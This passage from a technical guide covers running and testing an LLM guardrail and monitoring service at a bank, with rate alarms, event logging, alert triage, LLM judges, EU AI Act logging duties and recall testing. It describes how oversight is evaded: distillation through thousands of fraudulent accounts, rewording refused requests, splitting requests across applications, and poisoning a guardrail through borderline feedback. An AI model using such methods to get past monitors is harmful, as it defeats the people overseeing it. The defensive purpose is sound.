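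An attacker can also use many accounts. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes three campaigns in which, according to the company, competing AI developers used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect over 16 million exchanges with its model, Claude. Many of the prompts looked harmless individually. Anthropic says it detected the campaigns by their volume, repetition and coordinated timing, and linked accounts through IP addresses, payment methods and request metadata. Tracking activity by user ID may therefore not be enough, although opening thousands of accounts would be much harder at a bank that verifies identities.

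### What linking costs in privacy

To link events, the service needs the same identifier for a person in every application, along with a session identifier and the application's name. It doesn't need the person's real name. The bank can replace each customer number with a pseudonym calculated from the number and a secret key. Each customer then has the same pseudonym in every application, and only someone with the key can recalculate it.

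The key is essential because an ordinary hash, which turns a number into a fixed code without a key, offers little protection for an eight-digit customer number. Anyone with the codes could hash all 100 million possible numbers and look up the matches.

Pseudonyms reduce the risk but don't make the data anonymous, because the bank can still reverse them. EU data protection law treats such data as personal. The text of the conversations may also identify the customer. Linking conversations makes the record more revealing, because questions about a missed payment, a divorce and a funeral form a detailed picture of someone's life, even if each question went to a different application. For internal tools, the same record gives the bank a way to monitor its staff.

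The bank can limit this by linking only flagged events and giving the key to a separate team that restores identities only for approved investigations. It could also change the key every month, but it would lose track of attacks that continue across the change. Adding IP addresses, devices and payment details would catch more attackers who use several accounts, but it would also link family members who share a tablet.

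### A rate alarm

The service can detect a rise in violations after an update without information about individual users. It only has to count flags and check whether the count is too high to be due to chance.

Suppose an application normally raises 4 flags an hour and now raises 12. If flags arrive independently at a constant average rate, the hourly count follows a Poisson distribution. The chance of exactly k flags is

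P(k) = e^(−4) × 4^k / k!

For exactly 12 flags, this gives a probability of about 0.00064. Adding the chances of 13 or more, which would also set off the alarm, brings the total to about 0.0009. Twelve or more flags in an hour would therefore be very unusual if nothing had changed.

However, the bank tests 20 applications every hour, or 480 tests a day. If each application normally raises 4 flags an hour, an alarm set at 12 flags produces 480 × 0.000915, or about 0.44 false alarms a day, roughly three a week. Testing five rules separately in each application, each with the same normal rate, would raise this to 2.2 a day. With the original 480 tests, raising the alarm level to 14 flags would cut false alarms to about one every 27 days.

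A higher level also misses more real changes. Even at 12, the alarm has only a 54% chance of going off in the first hour after the true rate triples. If the rate merely doubles to 8, the chance is 11% an hour, so detection takes about nine hours on average. A second alarm on daily totals would help. The normal total is 96, with a standard deviation of about 10, so a day with 192 flags would stand out.

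The service should also watch for unusually low counts. At an average of 4 flags an hour, the probability of three consecutive hours without a flag is about 6 in a million, so a gap that long probably means a detector or checkpoint has stopped working.

#### When flags don't follow the model

Flags rarely arrive at a constant rate. An application that averages 4 an hour may average 9 at midday and 1 at night. At midday, an alarm set at 12 flags an hour would go off in about one hour out of five with nothing wrong. At night, the same alarm would miss a jump from 1 to 8, even though a count that high has only about a 1 in 100,000 chance of occurring in an hour when nothing is wrong. The bank should compare each hour with the same hour on similar days, and divide flags by the number of responses so that a busy day doesn't look like a fault.

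Flags also come in bursts, for example when the complaints tool processes a batch of similar letters or a news story prompts hundreds of customers to ask about the same fund. In a Poisson distribution, the variance equals the mean, so the bank can check whether the model fits by comparing the two in past counts. If counts average 4 but have a variance of 12, a negative binomial distribution, which allows for bursts, gives a 3.9% chance of 12 or more. The alarm at 12 would then produce about 18 false alarms a day instead of 0.44. The bank can set the alarm level using this distribution or directly from several months of past counts.

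A single user can set off an alarm by sending the same question nine times. Counting each user once per rule per hour prevents this. The service should also keep the raw count, since repetition may be a sign of probing.

A baseline that updates itself can miss a gradual change. If the application gives wrong rates slightly more often every week, a comparison with last week will never look unusual. The bank should also compare current outputs with those from a fixed period when it knew the application was working well.

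### Attack, malfunction or harmless change

An alarm shows that something changed, but the cause could be an attack, a malfunction or nothing harmful. Suppose flags for INV-3, the bank's rule on investment advice, triple in the customer assistant. The events usually contain clues:

| What to check | Attack | Malfunction | Harmless change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who triggers the flags | A few accounts, or many that share a device or address | Customers with nothing obvious in common | Customers with a shared interest, such as those who received a fund brochure |
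| When the rise began | At no particular point in the release schedule | Soon after a model, prompt or data update | With a campaign, a market fall or a detector update |
| What users wrote | Reworded versions of refused requests | Ordinary questions | Ordinary questions about one subject |
| What the replies contain | Refusals, with some violations | Real violations | Mostly compliant replies, or violations at the usual rate per question |

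These are tendencies, and causes can overlap, as when a faulty update creates a weakness that attackers then find. The quickest check is to read the 12 flagged replies. If the replies comply with INV-3, the detector or the customers' questions have changed. If they contain real advice, the bank can compare versions of the assistant and may have to restore the old one.

A staged release makes that comparison easier. If half the customers get a new prompt, market news and time of day are the same for both groups. Suppose the new prompt gets 12 flags and the old one 4. If the prompts were equally good, each of the 16 flags would be equally likely to come from either group, and the new prompt would get 12 or more about 3.8% of the time. That is much weaker evidence than the earlier 0.09%, because the old prompt's 4 flags are also a small sample. The bank should collect more data, unless the violations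 are serious enough to withdraw the prompt at once.

### Testing a claim of anomaly detection

"Anomaly detection" can mean anything from a Poisson alarm to a neural network, so a buyer should ask what the product counts, what it compares the count with and how often it runs the comparison. The buyer can then test most of the vendor's specific claims.

| Claim | Test |
|---|---|
| The product detects sudden rises | Replay several quiet weeks and count the alarms. Then add enough flags to triple one application's rate, and measure the time to the first alert. |
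| It detects drifting conversations | Have staff write some, along with harmless conversations that change subject just as often. |
| It links activity across applications | Use one test account to send parts of a request to several applications, then repeat with several accounts. |
| It detects unknown attacks | Keep one type of attack secret from the vendor and test it. The result applies only to that type. |

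False-alarm results in these tests depend heavily on whether the harmless scenarios resemble attacks. In Azarafrooz's experiment, the model that read the full log raised no false alarms on 14 ordinary scenarios but 7 on another 14 that looked like attacks. An average over all 28 would have hidden this difference. Azarafrooz also warns that the benchmark's scores don't support claims about rates on real traffic.

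The timing of the first alert also matters. In *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026) tested 17 monitoring set-ups on transcripts of AI agents. They counted a detection as timely only if the first flag came after the agent's first harmful commitment and before it completed the harmful task. Some monitors separated harmful transcripts from harmless ones well, with an AUROC of 0.95 on requests split into parts, but every monitor was poor at flagging these attacks at the right time.

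Pramod and colleagues compare the monitors' recall at a false positive rate capped at 10%. At that rate, the bank's 250,000 daily conversations would produce about 25,000 false alarms. The bank should set a false alarm limit that its reviewers can handle, then ask how many staged attacks the product catches before the harm is done.

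## From events to alerts, dashboards and records

The bank's guardrail service checks a million responses a day, and people can read only a small fraction of them. The events it records need enough detail for software to pick out those that need human review, and for an auditor to work out months later why the service acted as it did. The events also describe real customers' conversations, so the bank has to protect every extra field it records.

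### What an event should contain

Suppose the customer assistant drafts "At 58, you'd do better to sell your bond fund", and the service blocks it under INV-3, the rule on investment advice. The event might look like this, with invented entries:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Event identifier and time | ev-0091442, 5 October 2026, 09:14:32 UTC |
| Application and release | Customer assistant, release 8.2 |
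| Text checked | Draft reply |
| Rule and version | INV-3, version 5 |
| Detector and version | Investment guard model, version 14 |
| Score and threshold | 0.97, with a threshold of 0.95 |
| Mode | Enforced |
| Action requested | Block and offer an appointment |
| Action carried out | Blocked, appointment offered |
| Time taken | 412 milliseconds |
| User | Pseudonym u-7f3a91 |
| Conversation and trace | c-55d0e2, t-90b7c4 |
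| Redacted excerpt | "At [age], you'd do better to sell your [investment]" |
| Full text | Pointer to restricted storage, which deletes the text after 30 days |

The event should record the threshold as well as the score, because the bank may change the threshold later. The requested action and the one carried out are separate fields because the service gives the verdict but the checkpoint acts on it. If the two actions differ, the checkpoint is probably faulty. The mode field keeps shadow-mode verdicts out of the count of blocked replies.

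The trace identifier links the event to the request, the database lookups and the model call that produced the draft. If the assistant quotes a stranger's account number, an engineer can use the identifier to find the faulty lookup.

An event about a leaked account number shouldn't contain the number, or the log becomes a second leak. The detector has located the number, so it can mask it in the event's excerpt. Reviewers who need the whole reply can follow the event's pointer to the full text. Once the bank deletes that text, the pointer no longer works, but the event still counts in the statistics.

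The service can write one event for all the rules a reply complied with and a separate event for each rule it broke. At about one kilobyte each, the bank's events would take up roughly a gigabyte a day, so storage is rarely a good reason to leave out a field.

### OpenTelemetry as a common format

Without a shared format, 20 teams will use different names for the same field. OpenTelemetry, an open-source project for collecting data about running software, publishes standard names called semantic conventions, including a set for generative AI. In OpenTelemetry, a trace is the record of one request, and each step in it, such as a model call, is a span.

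OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for Generative AI events* defines an event for the result of evaluating a model's output. The event has fields for the evaluation's name, a score, a label such as "pass" or "fail", an explanation and the response's identifier. It includes a label because a score of 1 can mean "relevant" in one system and "not relevant" in another. It also has an error field, so it can record a check that timed out.

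The event has no fields for the rule's version, the threshold or the action, so the bank would have to add them. *Comparative Framework Analysis for Enterprise Generative AI Applications* takes this approach, using OpenTelemetry's conventions with local extensions for decisions that the standard doesn't cover. Microsoft's tracing component for guardrails records each check as a span under the operation it protects. One trace can then show that the account detector passed a draft and the guard model blocked it.

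#### An unfinished standard

The generative AI conventions are still changing. Greptime (2026), a database vendor, lists changes to them in every release from 1.37 to 1.41. Version 1.37 replaced the field for the model's provider, and version 1.38 added the evaluation event. The conventions moved to their own repository in June 2026, according to Datadog's *OpenTelemetry News*. In August, the gateway vendor TrueFoundry still described them as in development and "not a finished schema".

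These changes can break a dashboard without causing an error. A chart that filters on the old provider field will show nothing from an application that uses the new one. OpenTelemetry tells developers of existing tools to keep the old names by default and let users opt in to the new ones, so some of the bank's applications could use the old names while others use the new ones. Even a single vendor's products can record different fields for the same kind of model call, as NVIDIA documents for two of its guardrail engines.

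The bank can protect itself by storing events in its own fixed format and translating incoming data into that format when it collects them. PayPal's rule for its usage records is that new versions may add fields but never remove or rename them, so old queries keep working.

These conventions make recording the text of prompts and replies optional, and OpenTelemetry's *Gen AI* warns that the text is likely to contain personal data. A team that turns on content capture to debug one fault may copy customers' conversations into a monitoring tool that hundreds of engineers can search.

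### How records get lost

Sasidharan and colleagues report that PayPal's gateway used to lose usage records without any warning. The service that makes access decisions placed each record in a queue in its own memory and sent it on later. Records disappeared in four situations:

- The queue was full.
- The service had used up its attempts to send the record.
- The service was shutting down.
- The client disconnected before the end of the response, when the usage figures arrive.

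The lost records were probably not a random sample. Queues fill up at busy times, and services shut down during releases, which is also when new faults appear. At the bank, a customer alarmed by an answer may close the app halfway through, and this design would then lose the record of that answer.

PayPal solved the problem by moving the record to the access log of Envoy, its proxy. Envoy writes an entry for every exchange, even if the client disconnects, the gateway rejects the request or the decision service is down. The decision service adds the caller's identity and the cost from data already in memory, without an extra network call. Envoy outputs each record as a line of text, and a separate program on the same machine sends it to a log service, which passes it to a data warehouse. Some records may arrive twice, so the warehouse removes duplicates using an identifier that the gateway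 generates and clients can't forge.

A few records can still go missing. If the proxy crashes, it loses up to a few seconds of entries it hasn't yet written. If the whole machine fails, it loses the last few seconds of unsent records. During the move, PayPal ran both systems in parallel and compared their records.

The engineers also found a fault that showed up only in a test of the complete system and could have gone unnoticed for months. Envoy discards information from the decision service unless its configuration explicitly permits it. Without that setting, the records still arrive, but every column that depends on this information is empty.

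The bank can record verdicts on replies the same way PayPal records usage and cost. Its checkpoint can write each event to the local disk before delivering or blocking the reply, and a separate program can send the events on. Every night, the bank can match these events by identifier to the drafts in the gateway's log. Matching shows which events are missing, whereas the comparison of daily counts described earlier shows only that some are missing.

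Monitoring tools also lose records when they keep only a sample of traces to save storage. If the bank stored its verdicts only in traces and kept a random 1% of them, about 104 of the 10,445 daily flags would remain. Guardrail events need their own storage or an exemption from sampling.

### Turning events into alerts

An alert needs a severity, a recipient and a deadline. Severity depends on the rule and on whether the text reached anyone. If the service blocks a stranger's account number, the bank has a fault to fix. If a customer receives the number, the bank also has a data breach. The bank might use these levels:

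| Severity | Example | Recipient | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | A customer received another customer's account number | Privacy team, by phone at any hour | 30 minutes |
| High | An application has stopped sending events, or its flags have risen sharply | The application's on-call engineer | 1 hour |
| Medium | The service blocked investment advice | Compliance reviewers | End of the next working day |
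| Low | The assistant wrote a school essay | The application's team, in a weekly summary | None |

The critical deadline is short partly because the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires an organisation to notify the regulator within 72 hours of becoming aware of a personal data breach, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk.

Grouping events prevents one fault from producing many alerts. If a broken lookup produces 30 wrong account numbers in an hour, the engineer needs one alert with a count of 30 and links to the events. The service can group events by application, rule and release, then notify the engineer again only if the count grows tenfold or the severity rises. PayPal similarly sends one email to a user who crosses a spending limit, rather than one for every later request, and sends managers a digest.

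Suppression stops notifications about a known problem. Suppose a new brochure sentence triggers INV-3 hundreds of times a day, and the rule's owner has confirmed that the sentence is harmless. The bank can mute alerts for that sentence in that application until it has corrected the detector. Muting the whole rule would be quicker but would also hide real advice. Every suppression should have an owner, a reason and an expiry date, and the service should keep recording the events.

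Alerts about a detector's mistakes should go to the rule's owner, and alerts about an application's mistakes to the team that runs it. Often, no one can tell which kind of mistake caused an alert until someone reads the reply, so reviewers need an easy way to pass alerts on. They should also record whether each verdict was right, wrong or unclear under the rule. Unclear cases can become new examples in the rule's text.

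### How many flags people can review

The single detector with a 1% false positive rate and 90% recall flags 10,445 replies a day. Reading them all at two minutes each would take about 348 hours, which would require 58 people reviewing for six hours a day.

Many flagged replies are likely to be near-copies, because an assistant often gives the same answer to the same question. Suppose 8,000 of the flagged replies fall into 200 groups of similar replies, and the other 2,445 are unlike any of the rest. Reviewers could read three replies from each group and all 2,445 of the others.

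| Method | Replies read per day | Hours | What remains unread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read every flag | 10,445 | 348 | Nothing |
| Read three from each group and every single flag | 3,045 | 102 | 7,400 replies in groups |
| Read three from each group and one in five single flags | 1,089 | 36 | 9,356 replies |
| Read what a second detector keeps | 928 | 31 | 9,517 replies, with about 22 real violations |
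| Read a random sample | 400 | 13 | 10,045 replies, with about 433 real violations |

Grouping can hide violations. If two of the 40 replies in a group violate a rule, there is an 85% chance that three randomly chosen replies will include neither. Groups should therefore contain only replies with nearly the same wording. The bank shouldn't use this shortcut for account numbers, because each wrong number may belong to a different person.

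The random sample is the best of these for measuring the detector. Reviewers would expect to find about 17 real violations in 400 flags, which would put precision between roughly 2.7% and 6.7%. But sampling is a poor way to find the customers who need help. Leaving a blocked reply unread mainly means that somebody got an unnecessary refusal, whereas a customer may act on bad advice if the service delivered a violating reply, flagged it afterwards and nobody read it.

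The bank could read every delivered reply flagged under its most serious rules, then divide the remaining time between grouped alerts and a random sample. It should also match the number of alerts to its staff. If 928 arrive every day and the team can read 800, after 30 days it will have 3,840 unread, nearly five days' work, and can no longer count on meeting the deadlines in the severity table.

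### What a dashboard should show

A dashboard should show whether the checks are running, how often they interfere and how often they are wrong:

| Measure | How to calculate it |
|---|---|
| Coverage | Replies with a verdict from every required detector, divided by all replies the application produced |
| Unchecked traffic | Replies delivered after a check failed, and how many of them the service has checked since |
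| Action rates | Share of replies that the service blocked, redacted or held, by rule and application |
| Overturned decisions | Share of a random sample of actions that reviewers reversed |
| Delay | Median and 99th percentile, by application |
| Review backlog | Number of open alerts and the age of the oldest |
| Rules in force | The version each checkpoint enforces, next to the latest saved version |

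Coverage needs a separate figure for each application. If a small tool produces 1,000 replies a day and none of them go through a check, the bank's overall coverage is still 99.9%.

The dashboard also has to distinguish zero from missing data, a problem that OpenTelemetry raises in *When Missing Telemetry Is the Signal* (2026). It can do this if the service records passing replies as well as failing ones, because an application that normally sends 50,000 events a day and suddenly sends none has a fault.

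#### Figures that mislead

Many products display a large total of "threats blocked". For the bank, that total would be 10,445 a day, of which 9,995 would be harmless replies. If the detector's false positive rate doubled, the total would nearly double to 20,440, and the service would appear to be protecting customers better. If the detector began to miss more violations, the total would fall, which might look like a decline in attacks.

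A "compliance rate" has a similar fault. The detector passes 98.96% of the bank's replies, but it wrongly flags 9,995 harmless replies and misses 50 violations. The true compliance rate in this example is 99.95%.

Overturned decisions are a useful measure of errors only if reviewers choose cases at random. If customers appeal against 200 blocks and the bank reverses 190, the 95% reversal rate is weak evidence about the other 10,245 blocks, because the people who appeal are mostly those with a good reason. A low number of appeals isn't reassuring either, since most people who get an unhelpful answer leave without appealing.

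### govllm and its small judges

Some tools go further and measure compliance with the law itself. *Who judges the judges?* (Dussert, 2026) describes govllm, an open-source framework that scores chat responses against criteria based on the EU AI Act, the GDPR and other rules. It runs entirely on an organisation's own machines. Dussert argues that organisations should measure compliance continuously because a system that was compliant at launch may not remain compliant.

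The bank's gateway publishes an event for each chat response to a shared message channel, or bus, where other programs can read it. The user's interface, rather than this event, starts the compliance check after the response arrives. An application that used the gateway without that interface could therefore produce chat events but no compliance scores. The bank could avoid this by having the gateway or the bus start every check.

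Small language models act as judges. Each criterion has four yes/no questions, such as whether a response acknowledges its limitations. Dussert tested four judges on 49 annotated examples, with the questions in three different orders:

| Judge | Parameters | Average agreement with the annotations |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-mini | 3.8 billion | 69.1% |
| Gemma 3 | 4 billion | 66.3% |
| Qwen3 | 1.7 billion | 60.2% |
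| Mistral | 7 billion | 51.5% |

Mistral, the largest model, did barely better than the roughly 50% expected from a coin toss, although its explanations matched its scores 92.7% of the time. Its agreement was identical in all three orders. This would fit a judge that gives much the same answers whatever it reads, and Dussert found that small models tend to answer "compliant" by default.

Phi-4-mini's agreement on the privacy questions fell from 77.5% to 52.5% when the same questions came in a different order. Sometimes a judge described a violation in its explanation and then marked the response as compliant. Software can search for such contradictions, but a simple search for negative words also catches harmless phrases such as "no unexplained acronyms".

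Giving each criterion to the judge that did best on it raised agreement to 72.6%. This is weak evidence of an improvement, because Dussert chose the judges using the same 49 examples. With nine or ten examples per criterion, the margin of error for each could be close to 30 percentage points. Larger judges may do much better than these four.

A promising idea in govllm is to send a response to a human reviewer when the judges disagree. Judges that share a bias can agree on a wrong answer, but disagreement could still help reviewers decide what to read first. In live use, though, govllm assigns only one judge to each criterion, so no disagreement can arise. An organisation would have to run several judges on each criterion, and Dussert leaves testing whether this works to later research.

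The framework can also automatically stop using a model when the judges' scores for it fall too low. The agreement rates above don't justify giving the judges that much authority. *Comparative Framework Analysis for Enterprise Generative AI Applications* recommends using such scores to prioritise work, not as proof of correctness or a condition for release. If the bank displays the scores, it should label them as a model's assessment and show the judge's measured agreement with people beside them.

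### Records as a risk

The bank's event store holds personal data that a thief could steal, a lawyer could seek as evidence in a divorce case, or an employee could read out of curiosity. Under the GDPR, the bank may keep only the personal data it needs for a stated purpose, and only for as long as it needs it.

The bank needs to store very little about most replies. The event for a reply that passed does not need an excerpt, because recording that a check took place is enough to calculate coverage. The text of a flagged reply is useful until someone has reviewed it and any appeal is over. Daily totals contain no personal data if the groups are large enough, and the bank can keep them for years to compare one year with another. Separate deletion dates for totals, events and full text are therefore better than a single date. Banking rules may require longer storage for some conversations, such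 as those about investments, and an open investigation can also justify delaying deletion.

Access should also differ by role. An engineer investigating slow checks needs delay figures but doesn't need to see conversations. A reviewer needs the text of the alerts assigned to them, and the system should record each time they open one. PayPal keeps the identity of callers out of most of its metrics and stores it in detailed usage records with access controls. Customers have a right to a copy of their personal data, which can include events stored under a pseudonym, so the bank also needs a controlled way to find one person's records.

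Internal tools raise the issue of employee monitoring. Events from the call summariser show when each employee worked and which calls went badly. A manager could use them to rank employees, although the bank collected them to find faults in the software. The bank should state the purpose in advance, tell staff what it records and exclude the events from appraisals. National employment law may also require it to consult staff representatives. The GDPR may require a formal risk assessment before systematic monitoring of employees begins.

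### Logging duties under the EU AI Act

For some applications, keeping records is also a legal duty. The AI Act's main logging and monitoring rules apply to high-risk systems:

| Article | Duty |
|---|---|
| 12 | A high-risk system must be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. |
| 19 | The provider, usually the developer, must keep the logs under its control for at least six months, unless other law sets a different period. |
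| 26 | An organisation that uses the system must monitor it, keep the logs under its control for at least six months on the same condition, and report serious incidents. |
| 72 | The provider must collect and analyse data on how the system performs after release. |

Articles 19 and 26 let banks keep these logs as part of the documentation that financial services law already requires. Article 26 also requires employers to inform workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system in the workplace.

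Most of the bank's 20 applications are probably not high-risk. An assistant that explains why a transfer failed is unlikely to qualify, but a system that assesses whether a person can repay a loan is on the Act's list. When Dussert wrote in May 2026, the European Commission was still consulting on guidelines for classifying high-risk systems, so the bank's lawyers should check borderline cases against the final guidelines.

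These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU has postponed them. The new date is 2 December 2027 for uses on the Act's list, such as credit assessment, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety laws, such as machinery. Dussert described the December 2027 date as awaiting formal adoption. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, July 2026) later reported that the amending law, known as the Digital Omnibus, came into force on 27 July 2026. The bank should confirm the articles and dates in the official amended text before it sets its deletion schedule.

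A guardrail event records only part of what a high-risk system needs to log. It shows that a check blocked a sentence, but someone investigating a refused loan would also need the application data, the version of the credit model and the name of the employee who approved the decision. The trace identifier can connect those records if the bank keeps them all for the same period, rather than deleting some after 30 days and others after six months.

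## Introducing, testing and protecting the service

If the bank's new service starts blocking replies in all 20 applications at once, one badly worded rule will cause trouble in all of them. It is safer to introduce the service in steps and to decide the conditions for starting each step in advance.

### From inventory to general enforcement

The table shows one possible plan, with example figures. The bank should write down its own figures before it starts, because a team with a launch date tends to accept whatever result it gets.

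| Step | What the bank does | Condition for moving on | Way back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inventory | Lists every application, its owner, its model accounts and every route by which its text reaches people | Every model account on last month's bills belongs to a listed application | Nothing has changed for customers yet |
| Shadow mode | Runs the rules on real replies for two weeks and records the verdicts | At least 99.9% of replies get a verdict within the time limit | Switch the rules off |
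| Review of would-be blocks | Has people label a random 400 of the replies that the service would have blocked | At least 40% are real violations, and no single type of ordinary question causes more than a tenth of the false alarms | Correct the rule and return to shadow mode |
| Enforcement for a small share | Blocks replies for 5% of customers for a week | The number of blocks matches the forecast from shadow mode, and fewer than one blocked customer in ten phones the bank | Return those customers to shadow mode |
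| General enforcement | Raises the share to 25%, then to 100% | Recall stays above 85% in monthly tests | Restore the previous policy |

With both checks from the earlier example, the service would record about 928 would-be blocks a day, or 13,000 in two weeks. If 46% of a random sample of 400 are real violations, the share among all 13,000 is probably between 41% and 51%.

After two weeks in shadow mode, the bank has a record of about 6,000 outputs that it delivered despite violations, and it can't ignore the serious ones, such as those that revealed a stranger's account number. For a precise rule about serious harm, such as the account comparison, a few days may be enough.

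Some problems don't appear in shadow mode. If the service checks copies after delivery, nobody learns how long customers would have waited, so part of the traffic should go through an inline check whose verdict the checkpoint ignores. Shadow mode also doesn't show how customers react to real blocks. Someone who gets a refusal may reword the question four times, which creates four more replies to check.

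Enforcing blocks for 5% of customers tests this on a small scale, with about 46 blocks a day, 25 of them on harmless replies. The bank should select customers for this group rather than individual replies, because otherwise a customer who asks the same question twice might be blocked the first time and get an answer the second.

Uber follows a similar order. Before a new policy reaches shadow mode, Pal and colleagues test it on three sets of examples: clear-cut cases that any version must get right, attacks and difficult borderline cases, and a sample of real traffic. The policy must meet fixed limits on all three, so a gain against attacks can't make up for blocking more ordinary requests. In shadow mode, the team reviews the messages on which the new and active policies disagree. The team then lets the new policy block messages in a limited share of traffic before it replaces the active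 one.

PayPal pilots new models and budgets with named groups of users. Each pilot has an end date and its own switch, which can be set to off, shadow or authoritative. An end date would be useful for guardrail trials too, because otherwise a trial can become permanent without anyone approving it.

### Policy bundles and rollback

The bank can restore an old policy only if it has kept all of it, so it should release policies as bundles. A bundle is a numbered file that nobody edits after release. It contains everything that affects a verdict: the rules, the thresholds, the detector versions, the guard model's instructions and the actions. If the bank stored these separately, it might restore version 4 of INV-3 but keep a threshold chosen for version 5, which would be an untested combination.

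At PayPal, the same saved settings always produce the same bundle. The bundle includes a snapshot of the organisation chart, because many of PayPal's rules depend on who reports to whom. The gateways can load a new bundle without restarting.

Uber keeps the lists that people edit separate from the policy in force. When someone applies the lists to a policy, the software copies them into a snapshot, and later edits don't change the snapshot. To change an active policy, the team clones the lists and edits the clone. The same snapshot then goes through shadow mode, limited enforcement and full activation, so the team activates the policy it tested. Because a snapshot is configuration, the team can update one agent's rules without redeploying the guard model that all the agents share.

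Keeping the last good version protects the bank from a bundle that won't load, but not from one that loads and then blocks the wrong replies. A rule that wrongly blocked 5% of all replies would stop about 35 a minute. If engineers noticed within ten minutes and the old bundle took another minute to reach every checkpoint, customers would lose about 380 answers. If rollback took an eight-hour working day, they would lose nearly 17,000. The bank should practise the rollback and time it, and could also have the service restore the old bundle automatically if the block rate rises to three times the forecast.

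A checkpoint can also have the opposite fault and keep its last good version for weeks because it can't fetch a newer one. An alert should go out when a checkpoint falls more than an hour behind the latest version.

#### Who approves a change

A platform administrator usually has to approve a PayPal business unit's request to change a spending cap. Nobody can approve their own request, and a rejection must include a comment. The system can also tie an approval to the exact changes the reviewer read, so it detects any later edits. Every change adds an entry to an append-only activity log.

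These rules would suit guardrail policies. The bank might ask the rule's owner to confirm the wording and an engineer to confirm the test results. It also needs a faster procedure for emergencies, such as a new kind of leak. The bank could let one person activate a rule immediately, provided that it expires after 24 hours unless somebody else approves it.

### Learning from corrections

When a reviewer overturns a verdict, someone has to find out what went wrong. If two people disagree about the reply, the rule's owner has to clarify the rule. If the rule is clear and the guard model misapplied it, the reply becomes a labelled example for choosing the threshold or training the detector. If the detector lacked a fact, such as the names of the people a customer has paid, the checkpoint should send it.

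Uber never lets such corrections change an active policy automatically. A separate program groups the errors and proposes changes to a draft, but it can't alter labels or approve its own proposal. Pal and colleagues use some examples to find improvements and keep others back to test them. They also limit how many examples can come from one source. Without a limit, a determined user could gradually change what the service blocks by sending hundreds of borderline messages.

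#### The danger of learning only from flags

Reviewers mostly read flagged replies, so nearly every mistake they correct is a harmless reply that the service blocked. The natural response is to add an exception or raise the threshold. Nobody corrects the 50 violations that the bank's first detector misses each day, because nobody reads them. Customers don't report them either, since they may be happy with the forbidden advice.

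Suppose the bank adds an exception for statements about what other customers hold, and false alarms fall from 9,995 to 5,000 a day. The exception also lets through 50 more violations that use the same wording. The dashboard shows an improvement because precision rises from 4.3% to 7.4% and complaints fall, but missed violations have doubled from 50 to 100. After several such exceptions, the service might catch very few violations, even though it raises few false alarms.

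To avoid this, the bank needs labels for replies that the service let through. At Uber, a stronger model classifies messages without access to the guardrail's verdict. People then review the cases where the two verdicts differ and a sample of those where they match, in case both are wrong. The bank should also rerun its full set of known violations before it accepts any exception.

### Finding applications outside the service

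A guardrail can't check an application that nobody connected to it, and such an application sends no events that would reveal the gap. Its model use still incurs vendor charges, so the bank can look for unconnected applications by comparing those charges with the traffic that its own service recorded.

Usage records like PayPal's, described earlier, would make this fairly easy because they show the tokens and cost of each request. The bank could add up these records for each vendor account and compare the totals with the invoice.

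The bank has to make the comparison for each account and key. If its responses use 1,000 tokens each, including the prompts, its vendors will bill about 30 billion tokens a month. A 1% difference in that total could come from time zones and retries, or from an unchecked application that produces 10,000 replies a day. The difference is much easier to interpret when those 300 million tokens appear under an unfamiliar key.

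The bank can't find all of its AI use through bills. A model on the bank's own machines produces no invoice, so the bank should also check which teams use its accelerators. Purchased software may include an assistant in the price of each seat, and only the purchasing department may know about it. Employees sometimes pay for a model account by company card, so expense records are also worth searching.

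A match shows that traffic crossed the gateway. To confirm that the finished replies also went through the detectors, the bank still has to compare drafts with verdicts, as described earlier.

### Sending known violations through every path

The most direct test of a running service is to give it violations and count how many it stops. The bank writes 200 replies that break its rules and sends them through the live system. If the service stops 180 of them, its measured recall is 90%, with a 95% interval of about 85% to 93%.

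A model rarely produces the violation a tester wants, so the test needs a substitute for the model that returns prepared text. PayPal uses a simulated model in this way for its end-to-end tests. The prepared reply passes through the application's code, the checkpoint and the detectors like any other draft. It should go to a test account, so a miss harms nobody. The bank needs to mark these replies in its records to keep them out of the statistics, but the detectors must not receive the mark.

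Testers should check the customer's screen as well as the event, because the service may return the right verdict while the app displays the reply anyway. They should also test each route separately, including streamed answers, emails, long replies and the backup model that takes over when the main one fails.

Overall recall may not reveal that one application's checkpoint has stopped working. If 200 violating test replies are spread evenly across the 20 applications, each gets ten. If the complaints tool's checkpoint were switched off, all ten of its violations would get through, but overall recall would fall only from 90% to 85.5%, which is still within the original interval. The results for that application alone would make the fault clear, because a check that catches 90% of violations has about a 1 in 1,000 chance of missing even three in a row, if its errors are independent.

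The bank can therefore run two tests. Every hour, it sends one obvious violation along each path to confirm that the parts are still connected. Once a month, it sends 200 varied violations to measure recall.

The monthly result is only as reliable as the examples. If the bank takes them from its archive of blocked replies, it will test the detector on violations it has already caught, and recall will look far too high. Better sources are customer complaints, missed violations found by hand, and people who write violations without having seen the detector's instructions. The set should change regularly, and it should include harmless replies that resemble violations, because a service that blocked every reply would catch all 200 violations.

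### Looking for misses in ordinary traffic

Invented violations may differ from real ones, so the bank will also want to know how many real ones get through. Reading a random sample of unflagged replies is a poor way to find out, because violations are so rare.

Suppose reviewers read 3,000 unflagged replies, which takes 100 hours at two minutes each, and find no violations. By the rule of three, the upper limit of the true rate, with 95% confidence, is about 3 divided by the sample size, or 0.1%. About 990,000 replies a day go unflagged, so the bank could still be missing roughly 1,000 violations a day, twice the total of 500 in this example. A service that caught nothing would have a 22% chance of passing the same test.

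The bank's first detector misses 50 replies a day that it should flag, or about 1 in 20,000 unflagged replies. To find three on average, reviewers would have to read nearly 60,000 unflagged replies, which would take about 2,000 hours. Even then, finding three would be consistent with anywhere from about 10 to 146 misses a day.

#### Sampling by score

Misses are not spread evenly. If the detector is any good, most of them have scores just below the threshold, so reviewers should read more replies there. Suppose the 20,000 highest-scoring unflagged replies each day contain 45 of the 50 misses:

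| What reviewers read | Replies read | Misses found on average |
|---|---|---|
| Random unflagged replies | 3,000 | 0.15 |
| Random unflagged replies | 60,000 | 3 |
| Random replies from the 20,000 with the highest scores | 2,000 | 4.5 |
| Random replies from all the others | 1,000 | 0.005 |

In 100 hours of reading, reviewers find about 30 times as many misses with the last two rows combined as with the first. They can spread the work over a month if the rates stay about the same.

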